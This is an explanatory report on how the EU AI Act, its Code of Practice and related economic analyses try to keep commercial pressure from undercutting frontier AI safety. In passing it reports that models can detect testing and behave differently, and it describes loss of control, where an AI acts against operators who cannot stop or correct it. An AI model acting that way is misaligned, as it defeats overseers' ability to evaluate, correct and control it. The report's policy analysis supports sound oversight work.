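# Regulating frontier AI: how the EU AI Act and other early laws try to stop profit from overriding safety

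## Why might an AI company spend too little on safety?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of study and, when a company sets them up as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few companies can afford to build them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The main American developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX). Their Chinese rivals include Moonshot.

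The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed with laws aimed at the largest developers. The economic concern behind these laws is that a company may test a model less than the public would want if it earns money by releasing the model early and pays for only part of any damage the model causes.

The lawmakers had in mind large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Anthropic told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets and breaking into a few of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because the companies'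 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Most of the leading companies have responded by publishing a safety framework, a document that says which dangers the company tests for, what results would worry it and what it would then do. A typical commitment is that if a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattack, the company will add certain safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025. On its own, a safety framework is a form of self-governance, in which a company sets its own safety rules, tests itself against them and decides whether it has passed. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is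 acceptable. Safety therefore depends a good deal on what the company stands to gain and lose when it makes that decision.

### Outsiders bear the harm, and buyers cannot see the risk

If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the company that built the model. Economists call this an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, illustrates it with Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians as well as the customers in the cars. Customers will pay for their own safety but have much less reason to pay for a stranger's, so a company that protects strangers recovers little of the cost in sales.

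Even customers who care about safety have trouble judging it. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Published test scores are of limited help. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions, so a buyer comparing scores would probably have missed the difference. Regulators face the same difficulty, and they also lack the training data and internal test results that companies keep private.

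AI companies also struggle to judge the safety of their own models. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Companies have legal reasons to mention every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely those risks are, but this one fits what independent researchers have found. If nobody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the safe one fetches no higher price, which gives companies less reason to spend on safety. A company that overrates the safety of its own model will also spend too little, even without bad intent.

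### Harm can exceed what the company is able to pay

Making companies pay for the damage they cause, including damage to outsiders, can fail to make them careful enough if the damage could exceed their assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, and so will treat the accident like a $30,000 one. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than L considers only x + p(x)y, and will generally take less care than is best for society.

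Suppose an AI company can spend $200 million on an extra month of tests that would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would avoid $500 million in expected harm at a cost of $200 million. But if the company has only $20 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. The tests would reduce its own expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. It would be spending $200 million to save $100 million, so it would skip the tests.

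The result depends on the legal rule. The sums above assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The tests then become worthwhile to the company once its assets reach $40 billion. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took too little care. Running the tests frees it from liability, so they become worthwhile once its assets exceed $20 billion. Shavell proved the general result that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because proper care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes the accident less likely. This advantage disappears if a court cannot work out what proper care would have been, which is a real possibility with such a new technology.

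A company as large as Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion harm. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its shareholders also stand to lose the company's market value, which settled at around $1.3 trillion after the shares began trading in November. The limit on assets therefore matters most for smaller developers, and for catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them. The laws are chiefly meant to prevent such catastrophes.

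For a rich company, liability is a weak deterrent mainly because the company might never have to pay. The developer of the model, the firm that built a product on it, or the user may be responsible for an AI-related harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice. In the example, even a company able to pay the full $100 billion would skip the tests if it thought its victims had less than a 40% chance of winning in court.

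### Rivals gain from any delay

Safety testing takes time, and delaying a new model can cost a company a lot of revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it 4% of one month's sales, the loss would exceed the $200 million in the example. Yeni Şafak also reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might let rivals without such limits improve their models faster. Anthropic had earlier dropped a pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind, and one executive cited competitors' speed as part of the reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

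The best-known analysis of this pressure is the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

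Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams therefore means less safety, because each team is less likely to have won anyway, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same.

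Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give for μ = 2 and e = 1. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so when μ = 2, skill can matter up to twice as much as recklessness.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
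| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak also knows it will probably lose if it is cautious. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of hostility between teams. This is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it, so the leader takes less care when the race is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Less hostility reduces the risk in every case. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

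*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model reduces every team's pay-off to zero. Racing can therefore produce too little safety even when no outsiders are harmed, and making companies bear all the losses from a catastrophe would not solve the problem.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single finish line, a single winner and a known trade-off between caution and speed, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Real AI companies release one system after another, and no company has held the lead for long. Askell and colleagues think an endless race can create the same pressure if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that being first may not. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists argue that latecomers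 often do better.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many steps, and teams can choose to follow or ignore safety precautions throughout. Larger groups again do worse, because they are more likely to include a team that always ignores the precautions and wins. There is also a little evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. This resembles what people in the industry describe, although players in a game may not behave as company boards do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of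 the American companies were coming to agree that progress might have to slow and that no single company could slow down alone.

### What pushes a company towards safety

A company seeking profit may still invest in safety, partly because its customers want it. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that Anthropic's commercial success follows from this demand. He told *Fortune* that companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is good for failures that customers notice, but weaker for a model that serves its customers perfectly and would also help a stranger make a pathogen. Anthropic has told investors that "the market will reward" safe systems, but also that the returns on its safety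 spending are unclear.

Reputation gives companies some reason to prevent harm to outsiders too, because a scandal about such harm can drive customers away. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which the public may find out that a team has ignored precautions, and the team then loses all its sales. If exposure is likely enough, taking precautions is more profitable. But exposure is least likely where safety is hardest to observe, and a scandal can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could harm the reputation of the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage from its mistake, and its careful rivals would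 share the rest.

Many employees of AI companies care about the consequences of their work, and employers have to listen to them because skilled researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but he is describing his own company, and in the same passage he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The petition is good evidence that staff care, but it also suggests that they did not think they had enough influence inside the companies. According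 to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later left, said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

The threat of lawsuits is most effective at making a company careful when the harm has an identifiable victim, a clear cause and a size the company can pay for. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance might not be adequate. That risk gives a company good reason to guard against ordinary accidents. The threat is weaker for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed the company's assets and the cause could be hard to prove.

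The strongest evidence against a purely financial account came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks to give staff time for safety and security work. No incident had forced the decision, and Amodei spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause shows that a company can give up time and money for safety in the middle of a race, even less than two weeks after selling its shares to the public. How much Anthropic gave up is less clear, since smaller-scale research continued. Amodei still argued that voluntary measures are insufficient and that only a law can ensure that companies in general comply, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

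These pressures are probably enough to make companies prevent failures that are frequent, visible and harmful to customers. They are least dependable for preventing rare disasters that harm third parties. Nobody has measured how far the companies' safety spending falls short. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, but no one can say whether that is low without knowing what further safety work would achieve.

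### What a law can change

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies bear much of the cost of a failure. A law on frontier AI can try to do the same in several ways.

The lightest form of regulation is disclosure, which requires a company to publish its safety framework or test results, or to report serious incidents. Buyers, staff and courts can then see what they could not see before, and carelessness is more likely to be discovered. However, disclosure rules do not require anyone to run the $200 million tests. In the race model, teams that know one another's capabilities also take more risks, so requiring companies to disclose their precautions seems safer than requiring them to disclose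 how far ahead they are.

A law can go further and require processes such as assessing risks and testing for named dangers before release. If every developer must spend time on these tests, testing puts each of them at much less of a competitive disadvantage. But the company may still be the one judging its own results. The usual remedy is an independent audit, in which an outside body with access to the evidence checks the company's safety claims.

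Licensing bars a company from releasing a model until a public authority approves it, which takes the final decision away from the party that profits from release. The authority must also be able to make that decision well, and Shavell saw the regulator's ability as the main limit on any direct regulation of safety. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

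Fines directly raise the cost of skipping safety tests. In the example, testing would cost the $20 billion company $100 million more than the company would expect to gain from it. A fine for skipping the tests would make testing financially worthwhile if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeded $100 million. If the regulator caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

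Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, does not require a regulator to decide in advance which tests are worth running. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, a limit that a law could try to overcome with compulsory insurance. An insurer that can observe how careful companies are will charge careless ones more. But Shavell showed that if the insurer cannot observe this, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance makes things worse. Such insurance may also be unavailable. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shavell also considered criminal penalties and a minimum level of assets for anyone who engages in a dangerous activity. He found faults in all of these remedies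 and suggested that a combination would probably work best.

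## What does the EU AI Act require, and who enforces it?

The EU AI Act combines several of these remedies. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand evidence and impose fines. The Act does not require a licence for these models, so a company can release one without approval. It also gives victims no new right to compensation.

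The Act deals mainly with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, rather than with frontier AI. Its rules depend on what a system is for, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). It allows high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, border control and policing, but the maker of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight before selling it. Lighter transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. All other systems face no requirements, and one estimate from when the Act was first proposed put their share at 85%.

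### Why models got rules of their own

This design did not fit general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. These models have no single use to classify, since the same model can answer a customer's complaint and help a criminal write malware.

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for frontier AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about halfway through the legislative process. The member states' governments agreed their position six days later, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with a list of duties for what it called foundation models. Negotiators reached a deal that December, according to European Sources Online's chronology, and the Parliament and the member states' governments formally approved it in spring 2024.

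There was also a practical reason to put duties on the model's developer. A firm that builds hospital software on someone else's model can't see how the model was trained or how it behaved in tests. If the rules had applied only to the finished product, that firm would have had to manage risks it had no way of knowing about.

### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose a systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Examples of systemic risk in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

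The dividing lines depend largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Smaller models can also count if they are versatile enough, and larger ones may not if they are narrow. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) and D is the number of word fragments the model learns from. By that rule, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments.

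The training compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass that threshold if it were trained on the same 17 trillion fragments.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can use it before seeing the model. The company knows the figure in advance and can't lower it by choosing easier tests. As training methods improve, however, the same abilities require less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

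*Article 52* of the Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will cross it. A company that decides in January on a training run that will pass the threshold in April must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, well before there is a finished model to test. If the company does not notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can put the model in the stricter class itself.

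In its notification, the company may argue that the model is an exception, for instance because it falls well short of the most advanced models despite its training compute. The company must prove this, and the Commission decides. The duties still apply in the meantime. According to the European Commission, they end only when it informs the company that it has accepted the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold.

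The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Commission, the criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools. A company can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

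The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts many small firms, and probably most people who remove the safeguards from a freely available model, because that usually takes very little compute.

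### What every provider must do

Most of the basic duties address the problem that outsiders cannot see what a developer knows. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The office can then check the documentation, but the public does not see it.

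Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of documents describing what it can and cannot do, so that they don't have to rely on benchmark scores alone. The provider writes these documents and may withhold trade secrets, so the companies still depend on its candour.

Two further duties protect authors and artists whose work ends up in training data. A provider must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors who have opted out, and it must publish a summary of the content it trained on. These duties address an externality, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe.

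Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before they release a model. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so this gives the AI Office somebody in Europe to deal with.

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, though not from the copyright duties. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a systemic risk. That limit makes sense because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

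### What the most capable models require

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. One, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, is to evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Because this duty applies to every competing provider, it should ease the pressure to race, but only to the extent that the tests are equally demanding. The phrase "state of the art" leaves room for a company to do less than its competitors.

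The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model. This provision addresses harm to strangers more directly than any other in the Act, and customers have little reason to pay to prevent that harm.

The provider must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. Because the reports go to authorities, they make carelessness harder to hide from the regulator but do less to help a customer choose between models or a victim prove in court what caused the damage.

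The last duty is cybersecurity, for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep rivals from stealing their models. But a thief could also use a stolen model to harm people who have nothing to do with the company, and the company has no commercial reason to protect them.

Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, and the company chooses, runs and interprets its own tests. Much therefore depends on the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that shows providers one way to meet their duties. A company that does not follow the Code must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Act presumes that a company complies with its duties if it follows a formal European standard covering them, but not if it follows the Code, so a standard would carry more legal weight once one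 exists.

### What applies when, and what the AI Omnibus changed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The table lists the dates from the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and adds the transition periods for existing products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
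| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

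The Commission could not fine companies for breaching the model duties during the first year the duties applied. It had also said it would treat companies as acting in good faith if they signed the Code but did not carry out all of it immediately. The extra time for older models has limited effect, because frontier companies earn most of their money from models that are only months old.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, set the high-risk dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses. The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The Commission had first proposed to start the countdown to compliance when the standards were available, with a final date as a backstop.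 The adopted law instead sets fixed dates that do not depend on the standards, so companies can plan around them.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The maker can keep selling new units in the meantime. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A later start exempts more systems, and a company with a nearly finished product has a reason to release it before the deadline.

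The Omnibus left the duties and enforcement dates for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It also added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can violate these bans without intending that use if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission had already opened an investigation of this kind into the platform X and its Grok tool in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

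The more important change for frontier companies is that the AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its powers over all these systems include entering business premises, copying records, questioning staff and imposing daily penalties until a company obeys. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American companies do most of their research elsewhere. These powers also apply only to AI systems, while the articles on general-purpose models give the Commission a different and shorter list of powers.

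### How the Commission can enforce the model rules

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities handle most other AI systems. Having one enforcer avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which relies on 27 national authorities (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

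The AI Office prefers to start by talking with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office had already held such dialogues during the year before it could use those powers.

Formal enforcement usually begins with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers send them. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel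 needs for its own work.

Documents show only what the company chose to test and write down. If they are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. This is the closest the Act comes to an independent audit of a frontier model, but the AI Office is not required to conduct one, so a company may release many models without being evaluated.

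Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then require a provider to meet the basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These demands are formally called "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", so its ability to demand better safeguards depends on its ability to test models well. Article 93 doesn't require such an evaluation before a withdrawal, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, although a regulator would presumably want strong evidence before taking so drastic a step.

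A provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation. A settlement could bring safeguards into use within months, while a contested decision might take years in court. But settling is risky because the company proposes the remedy and knows far more about the model than the officials judging it. For AI systems, the Omnibus expressly allows the AI Office to reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. Article 93 has no equivalent clause for models.

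The Commission can back all of these steps with fines if a provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. The provider can dispute the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

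Published accounts disagree about these maximums. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. But Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for documents, giving misleading answers, refusing access and disobeying an order. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99, which deals with AI systems. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions fines of up to 7%, but that ceiling is for banned uses. The difference over withheld information matters because a company might do better to hide a bad test result if hiding it carried a third of the penalty for the breach it revealed.

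The Commission has no statutory deadline for any of these steps, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The nearest precedent for the Commission's speed is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Christoph reports that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously.

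### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to the European Parliament and said that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. The Commission also expects the office to promote AI innovation, support research and represent Europe's approach abroad.

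The AI Office's staff has grown more slowly than some politicians wanted. Before the model duties began, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the office had only about 85 people, around 30 of them working on the Act, and called for more than 200. He pointed out that Britain's AI Safety Institute already had over 150 staff working only on advanced AI. Later, when the office had more than 125 staff, Transformer reported that it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year and was struggling to hire. If it had filled those posts without losing anyone, it would have had about 160 people, more than Virkkunen's reply suggests.

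The AI Office's funding is harder to assess. The Omnibus says the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. It lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but doesn't say the same for models. Christoph describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected budget and staffing inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus has also added chatbots and large platforms to the office's workload.

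Staff numbers are only a rough guide to what a regulator can do. Forty specialists can read safety documents, question companies and follow up weak answers, but independently testing several frontier models soon after each release would be much harder, especially if the models can detect when they are being tested. The AI Office can bring in outside help, and the Commission has invited bids for technical assistance, including evaluations of AI agents. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

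Some of that help comes from the Scientific Panel. It has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission. The panel can issue alerts, so warnings can come from these experts as well as from officials. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

The AI Office also relies on people to report what companies don't disclose. It has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may be its best informants, because they can know about a skipped test or a rewritten result that would never appear in a company's documentation. Companies that build products on a model can report its provider through a separate channel. Members of the public can complain too, but the complaint tool covers the providers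 of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Someone harmed by a criminal's use of a model would often not know which model was used, let alone whether its developer had broken the rules.

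## Under the EU's Code of Practice, who decides what is safe enough?

The Code of Practice gives details that the AI Act lacks on how to assess and reduce systemic risk. It lets each company decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The company sets its own limit, tests the model against it and decides whether the model has passed. The AI Office receives the company's reasons at about the time of release and can object afterwards.

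### What signing the Code involves

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including academics, campaign groups, national authorities and the AI companies.

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the transparency chapter includes a form that providers can use to document their models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose a systemic risk. Its nine authors include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers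 to test and secure their models.

Companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Those that sign can show compliance by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving it another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The Commission has indicated that it may be tougher on companies that do not sign.

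Following the Code gives a company limited legal protection. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that it brings a presumption that the company complies with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find a company in breach even if it carried out every measure.

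### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms whose models probably fall outside the safety chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No big Chinese developer is on the list.

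Meta has not signed any part of the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal on LinkedIn in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back both frontier AI in Europe and the European firms that build on it. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis, since the Code usually requires a company to bring in outside evaluators, for example, and Article 55 does not expressly do so. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign, because Meta has the same duties under the Act either way and now has no agreed method of showing that it meets them.

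### From the framework to the tests

Suppose a company has signed the Code and plans to release a new model on 1 October. On 1 March it notifies the Commission that the model's training will cross the compute threshold.

The company must then finalise its safety framework within four weeks, by 29 March. The framework must include risk levels, the safeguards for each, and how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also include a forecast of when the company's models will reach a higher risk level than any of them has so far, and whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions. The company writes the framework itself and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but the Code contains no step at which the Office approves it.

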